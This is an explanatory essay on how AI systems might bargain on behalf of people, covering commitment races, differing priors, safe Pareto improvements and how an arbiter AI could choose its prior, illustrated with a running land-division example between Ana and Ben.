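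Kokotajlo raised this objection when Macé, Clifton and Kollin published their proposal, arguing that agents that revise their priors like this can influence one another by doing things nobody had thought of, and will race to do so. Defenders of open-mindedness replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about these opponents all along, since she would then have chosen to swerve and ordinary opponents would have taken advantage of it. On this view, others can gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know.

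Kokotajlo asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which people threaten you because they have found out that you give in. He did think it plausible that an agent's revised prior is harder to influence than its current beliefs. If the agent had already considered some behaviour possible, seeing it doesn't change the prior at all.

Much depends on how the AI revises its prior. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities in the same proportions. It doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get, which is what matters to Ben. Macé and colleagues offer even odds only as an unrealistic illustration. They consider it slightly more realistic to ask what processes, such as evolution, produce different kinds of bargainer, and how often.

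An arbiter could estimate how many people would come to find shares below 0.8 worthless if nobody rewarded them for it. If it estimates 10 percent, it keeps refusing. In that case, Ben's conversion has shown the arbiter that such people are possible but hasn't made them seem common.

Even so, the AI or its builders might be tempted to make it closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An arbiter that never reconsiders would deter Ben more reliably, but it would never correct a prior that its designers got wrong.

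### Is there any hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent must choose its commitment before it reads other agents' commitments, and before it has thought so much that others can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is close, because the agent can wait as long as it likes before looking at the others.

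In the essay's main example, two agents divide a pie, and each fixes a demand without looking at the other's. If both demand 49 percent, there is no conflict. If both demand 51, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percent for every percent its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 percent each, so a small misjudgement destroys 6 percent of the pie. Without the extra punishment, an agent could demand 70 percent in the hope that the other would give in, and still keep 49 if it was wrong.

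Larger misjudgements are much more destructive. If both agents demand 60 percent, the same arithmetic leaves each with 20 percent, and if both demand two thirds or more, neither gets anything. The essay assumes that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well enough to avoid such losses.

Within days, the essay's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent that has committed to resisting ultimatums could make an exception for opponents who bound themselves before they could know about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't encourage people who don't know about it. But if agents make such exceptions, people benefit from binding themselves in ignorance, and the race may start again. The author still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

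An arbiter that wanted to be kind to genuine holders might want a similar exception for people whose values don't depend on its policy, since they would have the same values anyway. The leaders of a movement could exploit this exception if they knew about the policy and recruited people who didn't. The exception would cover the recruits because they committed themselves without knowing about the policy, and the leaders would get the reward they had planned for.

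An arbiter for human disputes also has less freedom to wait than two AIs that haven't yet looked at each other, because each year without a cut-off date gives movements another year to win converts. Its builders could immediately set an early date and take longer over the policy. Kokotajlo has similarly suggested that AIs in general work out a way of bargaining with good properties before they think about what hostile agents might commit to.

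### Do current AI models rush to commit?

Kokotajlo's argument assumes agents that respond only to immediate incentives, and some evidence suggests that current language models often behave this way. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. One such dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Because defecting is always the best response in that game, the result doesn't show whether a model would give in to someone who had already committed, or whether it would try to commit first.

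Prediction also matters, because a commitment influences only those who know about it or can foresee it. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, considers situations where AIs influence each other without communicating, so each has to predict what the other will do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test directly whether models are willing to commit. DiGiovanni's agenda proposes checking whether models make or recommend irreversible commitments without considering more robust alternatives, even when a user has asked for the commitment. Another proposed test would give a model a high-stakes decision, with enough time and tools to investigate, and check whether it commits without investigating. The simplest tests are conversations, and later ones would involve negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The worry is that a hasty commitment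 could rule out later agreements that would make conflict less harmful to everyone.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes how to run this research and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on its initial evaluations but gives no figures. The agenda cautions that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it's unclear how well evidence from current AIs will apply to future ones.

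Training can also change how a model thinks about such decisions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training the language model Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The training strengthened attempts that ended in defection, along with the reasoning that led to them. Afterwards, even when answering abstract questions, the model was more sympathetic to causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best causal effects and treats the other player's choice as fixed. An AI that followed this theory would give Ben his 0.8 if it met him after he had converted.

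The experiment involved one model and one kind of game, and a model's opinions about decision theory may not match how it bargains. Still, it suggests that builders who want an AI to bargain from a prior shouldn't assume that ordinary training will produce that behaviour.

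## What happens when bargainers start from different priors?

An arbiter AI that divides the unit has one prior and chooses one policy, so its policy can't clash with anyone else's. If Ana and Ben each have a representative AI instead, there are two priors and two policies, and a deal requires the two policies to be compatible. The same problem arises if rival governments each build an AI to settle disputes and neither accepts the other's authority.

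Suppose each representative must decide whether to commit to demanding 0.8 before it learns anything about the other. As in the earlier game of Chicken, each gets 0.5 if neither commits and 0 if both do. If only one commits, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. Each representative's prior gives a probability of 0.5 that the other will commit. The expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40 from committing and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 from not committing, so both commit and get 0.

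Ana's and Ben's representatives each chose the best policy by their own prior. The two priors contain the same number, but each is about the other representative. If each had known the other's prior, it could have worked out that the other was going to commit, and held back. But if both were going to hold back, each would have had a reason to commit. The only probability that both can assign to each other without this problem is 0.6, which comes from the game's symmetric equilibrium.

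A representative commits whenever it puts the other's chance of committing below 0.6. If Ana's representative estimates that chance at 0.5 and Ben's estimates it at 0.7, Ana gets 0.8 and Ben gets 0.2. If both estimate it at 0.7, neither commits and they split the unit evenly. Ana therefore does best with a representative that expects Ben's not to commit, as long as Ben's doesn't expect the same of hers.

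### Why better reasoning may not help

Soto argues in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that updateless agents in general face this danger. Agents with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies, just as agents may insist on different notions of fairness.

Soto's comparison with Go suggests that even superintelligent AIs might not solve this problem. He accepts that their ability to cooperate might improve faster than their ability to exploit each other, but says this is an extra assumption. He also worries that they could start with very different priors and commit before shared evidence brings their beliefs together. He doesn't think they can simply use the correct decision theory to find the nicest equilibrium either, because they may disagree about what counts as nice.

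One commenter proposed that agents should be updateless about what they observe but always update on the results of their own calculations. Thinking clearly would then never put them at a disadvantage by their own standards, and commitment races would end in a reasonable way. Soto replied that he would follow this policy if he were very sure that all other agents would too. Agents that expect to gain by ignoring the results of certain calculations may not adopt it.

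Bargaining can also break down when each side can read the other's code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. One person prefers slot 1 and the other prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all. Each side submits a program that can read the other's before choosing.

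Suppose each side thinks the other will probably submit a program that holds out for its own side's favourite meeting slot but yields to any program that never yields. Each side's best reply is then a program that never yields. Both sides submit one, so no meeting takes place. This can happen even though the programs can respond to each other, because each side has to choose its program by guessing what the other will submit.

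In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs with different ideas of fairness modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks bullying means demanding more than the Nash solution, while the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

These two solutions can be very close. In the earlier example where only Ana had square-root values, the first gave Ben about 0.667 and the second about 0.618. If Ben's AI demands 0.667 and Ana's will allow only 0.618, they disagree over 5 percent of the unit and may lose all of it. If they swapped rules, Ana's AI would ask for 0.333 and Ben's for 0.618, leaving 5 percent over. They clash only when each side uses the rule that favours it, but this is likely if each side picks its own rule.

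### Choosing an equilibrium and a prior

Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) treats building AIs as a game in its own right. Each builder chooses an AI, and the builders' payoffs depend on how their AIs then treat one another.

This game has many equilibria, and an AI that does well in one can do very badly against an AI designed for another. Suppose two teams each train a population of AIs to behave fairly, and the AIs within each population get on well. One population may have learned to take turns at winning and the other to equalise payoffs. These arrangements differ in Clifton's example, a lopsided game of Chicken where taking turns gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, and someone could call either one fair. If AIs from the two populations meet, they may punish each other for following a different standard of fairness.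 Neither team would discover this if it tested its AIs only within their own population.

Even AIs that agree about fairness may disagree about the facts, such as what the other side values or whether it is bluffing. The standard theory of games with private information assumes that the players share a prior. Clifton doesn't expect AIs from different builders to share one unless the builders coordinate. Many priors may be reasonable, and it is hard to learn about an agent's private information by watching the agent. The AIs might even model the same encounter as different games.

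He illustrates the danger with a threat. Suppose the target would lose 1 by giving in and 5 if the threatener carried out the threat. It should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed is more than 20 percent. The target puts the chance at 10 percent, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 30 percent and will give in. So the threatener commits, the target refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both. If they shared an estimate and knew it, a threatener would commit only when the target was going to give in.

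The defence against adopted values can break down in the same way. Suppose Ana's representative starts with a prior of one in ten that Ben is a genuine holder, so its policy is to refuse the 0.8 demand. Ben thinks its prior is seven in ten, so he expects it to concede. He spends years in the movement and comes back with the demand, the representative refuses, and he and Ana both get nothing. If he had known the actual prior, he would have kept his old values and taken half.

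A shared prior would prevent this breakdown, but it protects Ana only if the agreed figure is low. If both sides agree on seven in ten, her representative concedes, every Ben adopts the demand, and she gets 0.2.

Clifton suggests that the builders build a single AI together, which would put Ana and Ben back under an arbiter. He also suggests that they agree on a way to set a common prior for the most dangerous encounters. He warns that averaging the AIs' reported beliefs might not be enough, because the target of a threat would want to understate its belief that the threat was real.

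A commenter thought all this happened because the AIs don't know everything about each other, and argued that the result should be fairly good if even one of them knows who it is dealing with. Such knowledge can prevent breakdown. If Ana's representative knew that Ben's had committed to 0.8, it could accept 0.2 and save the deal. But a representative that does this gives Ben a reason to commit in the first place.

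### Agreeing on how to disagree

A more hopeful view is that AIs with different priors could still agree on a higher-level rule for resolving conflicts, and insist on their own demands only if that failed.

This would work in the first example. Each representative expects 0.40 from committing, so both would gain from a rule that gave them half each. But representatives with more optimistic priors would reject that rule. If p is the probability that the other side will commit, committing has an expected value of 0.8(1 − p), which is more than 0.5 when p is below 0.375. If both priors put p at 0.25, each representative expects 0.6, and no division of one unit can give them both that much. Two representatives that would otherwise commit can find a division they both prefer only if their values of p add up to more than 0.75.

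Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) make a similar point about Chicken in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, neither will see a coin toss to decide who swerves as an improvement. They add that players may claim to expect their favourite outcome whatever they really believe, because the claim helps them negotiate. So two representatives might fail to agree even when their real beliefs would allow a deal.

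They also have to agree on which higher-level rule to use. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both such rules, and each side will prefer the one that gives it more. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions that developers could put strong norms of impartiality into an AI's model spec, the document that describes how it should behave, and let others audit it. This would rule out a representative that always claims 0.8 for its own side, but it wouldn't decide between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, since both are impartial. Ana and Ben would then be arguing over 0.05 of the unit instead of 0.3, which might be easier to settle.

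Agreeing on a rule doesn't by itself protect Ana from adopted values. If both AIs apply the Nash formula to whatever values they find and choose a definite division, bargaining doesn't break down, and a converted Ben gets his 0.8.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky's rule for dividing $10, the subject of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, was designed for bargainers who disagree about what is fair.

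Suppose Ana's representative thinks Ben's fair share is f, and Ben demands a larger share, d. The representative accepts with a probability slightly below f/d, so Ben expects slightly less than d × f/d = f. The table uses a probability of exactly f/d and shows how much value different disagreements would destroy.

| Ben's demand | His fair share, according to Ana's representative | Chance of acceptance | Ben expects | Ana expects | Lost on average |
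|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 0.618 | 93% | 0.618 | 0.309 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The first row shows the dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which destroys about 7 percent of the unit under this rule. A disagreement between 0.5 and 0.6 destroys one sixth. Both disputes would destroy the whole unit if bargainers rejected every unfair demand. In the last row, each side thinks it deserves 0.8, and three quarters of the unit is lost on average. The rule therefore keeps losses small only when the priors are close.

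It also removes an ordinary Ben's reward for adopting the 0.8 demand, if Ana's representative calculates his fair share from the values he would have had anyway. If the representative applies the Nash formula to his new values instead, it may conclude that 0.8 is fair and always accept.

Ana's representative must also make its refusals final. If Ben could come back with a demand for 0.5 whenever it turned down 0.8, he would expect 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.686, so he would do better to start with the larger demand. Someone who has really converted won't come back, because he now finds half worthless. But if Ben has only bound himself to the demand, he might arrange a way out, and the representative would then have to refuse a fair offer.

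*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a real attempt to use the idea. Its author, who works in financial risk, told an employer before a performance review that the chance of staying would be 100 percent after the top rating, 90 percent after an average one and 50 percent after a very bad one. After an average rating, the author rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The employer didn't see the roll and had turned down the offer of a verifiable random number generator. Ben would be wise to insist on one, because Ana gains 0.2 each time her representative quietly accepts when it should refuse under the stated odds. If Ben expected this, he would always demand 0.8.

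A commenter there raised a harder problem. The other side might say it locked in its demand before it knew whom it would face. The published odds can't influence such a demand, so the responder must either follow them for no immediate benefit or give in. A representative that bargains from a prior will follow them if, under its prior, enough opponents can foresee its policy. If Ben's representative expected the responder to give in, both sides lose something, but they still reach a deal more than half the time.

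Another commenter asked why the responder shouldn't be greedier and publish, for example, a probability of accepting equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best offer would then be two thirds of the $10. The responder would accept that offer only 44 percent of the time and so expect about $2.96, which is less than the $5 from an even split. A better-designed schedule of odds could avoid this loss, but it would amount to an ordinary ultimatum. The rule limits what Ben can gain from an unfair demand, but it doesn't prevent Ana's representative from having a biased view of what is fair.

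### Making breakdown less destructive

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to the way the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. For example, two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory might instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war.

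This suits parties with different priors, because they don't have to agree about what is fair or what would have happened otherwise. The two AIs in DiGiovanni's agenda that each locked in a demand for 60 percent could keep those demands but agree beforehand to settle any clash with a simulated war. In another of his examples, one AI demands half the say over a successor's values, and the other demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Both keep their demands, but if they can't agree, they fight without the device.

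Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026) examines SPIs that rely on promises whose breach can be detected afterwards from the players' actions. In one kind, the players first promise what they will really do after each combination of announced moves. They then play a "token game", in which they announce moves that mean nothing in themselves.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld later worked out a token game for a version of Chicken. If both players dare, they get −9 each. If only one dares, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so the second player would normally never do it.

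In the token game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve". If both write "dare", they draw lots so that they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an expected payoff of −2. If only one writes "dare", the other really concedes, and a payment between them leaves the darer with 5 and the other with 3. If both write "swerve", the same method gives them 4 each. Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game has the same strategic structure as the original, and the players should play it the same way. Neither is worse off than in the original game, whatever they would have done there.

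Ana and Ben can't soften their own game like this. Three of their outcomes (0.8 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.5 each) use up the whole unit, so neither party's payoff can rise unless the other's falls. An SPI must leave those payoffs unchanged. Any formula mv + b that leaves both 0.8 and 0.2 unchanged must leave every number unchanged, including the 0 they each get if both commit.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme for outside bettors offers a way round this. Ana and Ben could sell an outsider the right to receive the unit if both commit, since otherwise nobody would get it. In the symmetric equilibrium this happens 36 percent of the time, so the right is worth up to 0.36, or 0.18 for each of them. Each then expects 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5, as much as if neither could commit. The buyer would have to trust that they hadn't secretly agreed not to both commit. But the sale adds 0.18 to each party's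 payoff whatever happens, so a party that commits alone still gets 0.3 more than it would from an even split.

No SPI can take that reward away, because Ben would have had 0.8 if Ana had given way to the demand, and anything less would leave him worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study promises not to use certain moves. If Ana and Ben both promised never to adopt the 0.8 demand, they would prevent the breakdown and end the reward, but the promise wouldn't be an SPI, because one of them might have got 0.8 without it.

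An SPI could even make adopting values strategically more attractive. In his agenda, DiGiovanni warns that parties who expect a clash to do little damage may choose larger demands, and that other parties will then refuse to take part in the SPI. He considers two possible safeguards. The first requires an AI to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part. The second requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part would pass the first test, but it would fail the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent knowing that the other side would stay out. DiGiovanni says the argument for the second test is less clear, though some researchers consider it important.

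Either safeguard would be hard to apply to Ben, who decides whether to join the movement years before anyone bargains. Suppose that two converts would toss a coin for the whole unit instead of getting nothing. If Ana doesn't convert, converting raises Ben's payoff, measured by his original values, from 0.5 to 0.8. If she does, it raises his expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. He should therefore convert either way, and so should she. If both converted, they would lose nothing on average compared with an even split, but anyone who disliked gambling would be worse off. Anyone who couldn't bring themselves to convert would get 0.2 if the other did.

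The parties also have to agree on which SPI to use, which can bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each side's program lists the results that side would accept in place of a breakdown, and the two programs choose a result that appears on both lists. Under certain assumptions, each party gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. In the meeting example, this guarantees each person something at least as good as slot 3. If Ana and Ben can divide the unit however they like, it guarantees them nothing, because giving everything to one of them is also efficient.

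One assumption is that each party is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate this way. An AI whose prior gave some weight to such punishment might not offer a list at all. DiGiovanni's agenda says this assumption needs more work. It also says the current procedure invites exploitation by offering a fallback even to parties who bargain harder because they have one.

### A waiting period for commitments

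In the opening example, each representative binds itself before it can see what the other has done. A compulsory delay would give them time to find out. Suppose both sides must register their commitments with a body they trust, and no commitment binds until a month later. Before the month is up, each side submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the side that registered second may make its decision depend on the other's.

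Ana's representative registers a demand for 0.8 on Monday. Ben's registers the same demand on Tuesday, before learning of Ana's. During the month, Ben's representative discovers the clash and submits "withdraw if Ana's demand stands". Ana's demand stands, so she gets 0.8 and he gets 0.2. The decisions have to be sealed. Otherwise, Ana's representative could prove early on that it would never withdraw, which would in effect commit it before the month was over, and both sides would race to do that instead.

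This prevents a breakdown only if the second side is willing to back down. A representative that bargains from a prior has already chosen what to do if it comes second. If its prior leads it to expect that most opponents will withdraw when faced with a firm second demand, its policy may be to keep the demand, whatever it learns during the month. The delay could still help by making it obvious which side everyone expects to give way. Even representatives with very different priors about each other might agree on that.

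Whoever registers first still gets 0.8, so both sides have a reason to hurry. A hasty commitment does less harm, though, when there is time to withdraw it. Either side might also commit secretly outside the registry, so registered commitments need to be easier to make or more credible than secret ones.

A waiting period does even less about adopted values. A registry can refuse to enforce Ben's contract for a month, but it can't suspend his conversion, and he will still find any share below 0.8 worthless when the month ends. The AIs could agree to ignore new values for the first month, but then Ben would only have to join the movement a month earlier.

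## Whose prior should the AI use?

If Ana's and Ben's representatives shared a prior, they could avoid committing to incompatible demands. An arbiter has only one prior. In both cases, somebody still has to choose the probabilities in that prior.

Suppose two arbiters differ only in what share of Bens they think genuinely hold the 0.8 demand. The first puts the share at 0.2, so refusing scores 0.2 and conceding scores 0.168. It refuses, and Ana gets half of the unit. The second puts the share at 0.4, so refusing scores 0.15 and conceding scores 0.176. It concedes, every ordinary Ben adopts the demand, and Ana gets 0.2.

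Ana therefore stands to gain or lose 0.3 of the unit depending on this number, and so does an ordinary Ben. A genuine holder has even more at stake, because the first arbiter leaves him with nothing he values. An estimate of 0.05 is no better or worse for Ana than 0.25, because both are below the threshold of about 0.31. Near the threshold, the arbiter's two scores are almost equal, so a small error there hardly matters by the arbiter's own measure, but it matters a great deal to the people in the dispute.

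### The designers' own estimate

The people who build the AI could use their best guess, but they may have a stake in the disputes, and their experience may mislead them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on movements that combine absolute certainty with hatred of outsiders, warns that AI governance researchers, most of whom grew up or work in rich, educated democracies, may overestimate how much other people care about truth. Builders with the same background may never have met anyone who would rather lose a valley than share it. They might therefore set the share of genuine holders too low, which would give genuine holders good reason to object.

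A small team is also easy to influence. A movement that would otherwise need 211 converts for every thousand disputes could try to persuade a few engineers or get its own members hired. The builders could make lobbying harder by keeping their estimate secret, but a secret policy would not deter people from adopting values strategically.

### Counting genuine holders

Basing the prior on a survey would rely less on the builders' guesses. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that illustrates what the evidence might look like. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. One question asked whether, if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

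The researchers counted people as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with this, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves such pain forever. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met this standard, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

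The survey measured support for eternal punishment, which isn't the same as unwillingness to compromise. Someone might support eternal punishment for tyrants and still agree to divide disputed land, or oppose it and still refuse to share a shrine. The essay does connect the two attitudes, citing research that found extremists more likely to hold sacred values, which they won't trade for anything. One of its examples is the Jerusalem site that holds the Al-Aqsa Mosque and is also the holiest place in Judaism.

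The essay gives two other figures that someone might use. One is its very rough estimate that 6 to 12 percent of the world's population are ideological fanatics, based mainly on support for ideological violence. The other is from the World Values Survey, in which over 90 percent of respondents in Pakistan said that their own religion is the only acceptable one. The table shows what the arbiter would do if it took each figure as the share of genuine holders.

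| Evidence | Share | Demand for 0.8 | Demand for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ideological fanatics worldwide | 6–12% | Refuse | Concede |
| Would create hell: US, Britain, Pakistan | 11–14% | Refuse | Concede |
| Would create hell: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | 19–25% | Refuse | Concede |
| Only their own religion is acceptable: Pakistan | Over 90% | Concede | Concede |

Pakistan appears in two rows, and the arbiter would refuse the 0.8 demand there on one measure and concede on the other. So whoever chooses the question largely determines the policy. But for the 0.6 demand, where the threshold is only about 0.02, the arbiter would concede on every measure.

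The essay lists several reasons for caution. The questions were abstract, translation may have changed their meaning, the online samples weren't representative, and some people may have rushed to earn more per hour. Many respondents also contradicted themselves. The researchers excluded nearly two thirds of the people they questioned, so different inclusion criteria could have produced quite different figures.

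At least these respondents had no reason to think their answers would affect how an AI treated them. If they had known that the survey would set the arbiter's prior, Ben's supporters would have wanted to appear uncompromising and Ana's supporters would have wanted to make Ben's side look flexible. In a sample of 1,084 where 20 percent are genuine holders, about 120 false answers would raise the measured share to 31 percent. Respondents could therefore defeat a defence against real changes of value just by lying about their values.

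Researchers could avoid this by using surveys from before anyone had heard of the policy, although those surveys probably didn't ask the right question. They could also look at how often people turned down good offers in past disputes. Faking such a refusal means giving up a good offer, but some of those people were probably holding out for a better one.

### Not knowing which side you will be on

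Another approach is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their place in the dispute. Forethought contrasts two versions of this idea. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that people behind such a "veil of ignorance" who maximise expected utility would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls argued in 1971 that people behind the veil would instead make the worst position as good as possible.

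In the dispute where only Ben can have the 0.8 demand, someone with an even chance of being Ana or Ben expects 0.5 − 0.25q if the arbiter refuses and 0.5 + 0.1q if it concedes, where q is again the share of genuine holders. Harsanyi's chooser therefore favours conceding whenever there are any genuine holders. Conceding to an ordinary Ben moves 0.3 from Ana to him and leaves the average unchanged, so only the genuine holder's gain affects the choice.

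Rawls's chooser also concedes, because the worst position is worth 0.2 under conceding and nothing under refusing. The chooser would concede even if only one Ben in a million were a genuine holder. Ana would object to both answers, since they bring back the reward for adopting the demand.

The answers differ when each party could be either a genuine holder or a convert. Conceding then leads to the game of Chicken, and Harsanyi's chooser prefers an even split when q is below about 0.31, as in the earlier argument about what people might agree to in advance. Rawls's chooser still concedes, because an even split gives a genuine holder nothing he values.

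Harsanyi's method therefore needs an estimate of q from somewhere else, and Rawls's method ignores q. Treating all possible sets of values as equally likely doesn't give a reliable estimate, because q then depends on how the sets are divided. If the list contains "ordinary" and "intransigent", q is one half and the arbiter concedes. If somebody divides "ordinary" into people who want a house, people who want a farm and people who want savings, q falls to one quarter and the arbiter refuses, even though nobody has learned anything new about Ben.

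The same problem can affect a Nash bargain among hypotheses about what people value, such as the one in Demski's *Geometric UDT*. Suppose the AI divides one unit between two hypotheses, giving x to the first. It maximises x(1 − x), so each gets half. If someone splits the second hypothesis into two versions that differ only in a trivial detail, and the same share satisfies both, the AI maximises x(1 − x)² instead, and the first hypothesis gets only a third. Treutlein's probability-weighted formula avoids this, but the AI then needs a probability for each hypothesis.

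### Agreeing before the facts are known

The builders could look for people who really are uncertain instead of imagining them. Forethought's deal between the United States and China depends on neither side knowing which of them will dominate. Their uncertainty is about power rather than values, since each country already knows what it wants.

Forethought measures the surplus from such a deal, which is what remains after giving each side enough to make up for its lost chance of winning everything. At even odds, the surplus is 98 percent of the total. It falls to about 60 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to about 9 percent when that chance is 99 percent. If both sides update sensibly on the same information, they should expect the surplus to shrink as they learn more, and so expect to lose by waiting.

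Ana and Ben might similarly agree on a policy before they know whether they will be intransigent. But most adults already know whether they would share the valley. A community could be uncertain about what its grandchildren will believe, but the grandchildren could object that they never agreed to the policy.

Forethought also considers deals that depend on the total amount of resources or on unsettled moral questions. For example, two people might agree that one will pay the other if lengthy reflection by an AI supports the existence of moral facts. This is closer to uncertainty about values, but both people already know how much they would want the resources under each answer. Ben, by contrast, would have to be unsure what he himself will care about.

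People can also fake uncertainty. Someone who secretly plans to found a movement could sign the agreement as an ordinary citizen and argue for a high estimate of q. And some people may not understand what they are signing. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government equally distributed vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. A community could similarly give up its bargaining position by accepting a value of q without realising that it would matter.

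### Must reasonable people share a prior?

Perhaps Ana and Ben should keep talking until they agree on q. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If they both know each other's current probabilities, know that they both know them, and so on, those probabilities must be equal, even if they've seen different evidence. So if Ana says 0.2, Ben says 0.4, and neither changes their answer after a full and honest discussion, they must have started from different priors or made a mistake in reasoning.

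Economists disagree about whether rational people must start from the same prior. Aumann defended the assumption that they do, arguing that differences in belief should come from differences in information. Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that economists should also use models in which priors differ. Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that the shared starting point is often fictional, because a model may describe people's current beliefs even though they never all believed the same thing. People who genuinely hold their values can object to hypothetical consent on the same grounds.

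Robin Hanson, another economist, asks where people's priors come from. Suppose Ben realises that he believes genuine holders are common because he grew up among them, and that he would have thought them rare if he had grown up with Ana. If he keeps his prior, he has to believe that his upbringing was a better guide to the truth than hers. According to Hanson, people who agree closely enough about how they got their priors should have the same priors. Hanson's argument would also count against a prior that someone adopted for gain, because its origin has nothing to do with how many genuine holders there are.

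More data won't necessarily settle the matter either. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, cite research on whether the death penalty prevents murders. The research estimated that each execution saved 20 lives or led to 60 more being lost, depending on which plausible statistical assumptions the researchers made. People with different priors may disagree about such a question indefinitely, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. The arbiter's question is similar, since it depends on what Ben would have valued if nobody had rewarded him for changing.

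### Pooling two priors

If Ana and Ben can't agree, the arbiter could average their estimates. Ana's 0.2 and Ben's 0.4 give 0.3, so the arbiter narrowly refuses. But if Ben reports 0.43 instead, the average is 0.315 and the arbiter concedes. Ana can respond by reporting a lower number, and both may end up exaggerating as much as they can. Reports of 0 and 1 average 0.5, so the arbiter concedes whatever the true share is. With the same reports, it would refuse a demand of 0.9, where the threshold is about 0.62. With many independent estimates, the median would be harder to shift, because someone already above it gains nothing by reporting a higher number.

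Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study a less arbitrary way of pooling. In their model, experts who want the same outcome but have different beliefs choose a policy by Nash bargaining. They settle on the policy that a single planner would choose if its belief were a weighted average of theirs. Each expert's weight is inversely proportional to the gain they expect from that policy, so pessimists count for more. If the expert who puts q at 0.2 expects a gain of 0.4 and the one who puts it at 0.4 expects a gain of 0.1, their weights are 1 and 4, and the pooled estimate is 0.36 instead of 0.3. In a dispute over the prior, experts could try to gain influence by exaggerating their pessimism.

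The timing of the bargain also matters. Experts use the evidence efficiently if they agree beforehand on how to respond to each possible result. If they wait for the evidence, update and then bargain, they tend to respond too little to it, because the bargain favours sceptics who have hardly changed their minds. If their beliefs differ enough, waiting can leave all of them worse off whatever the truth turns out to be. This supports choosing a policy in advance, but the experts have to commit to not renegotiating once they see the results.

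### A bargain that keeps both priors

The AI might not need to merge the priors. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers a machine that acts for two people with different beliefs as well as different wishes, and asks which policies are efficient, or "Pareto optimal".

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split, which is worth 20 to each.

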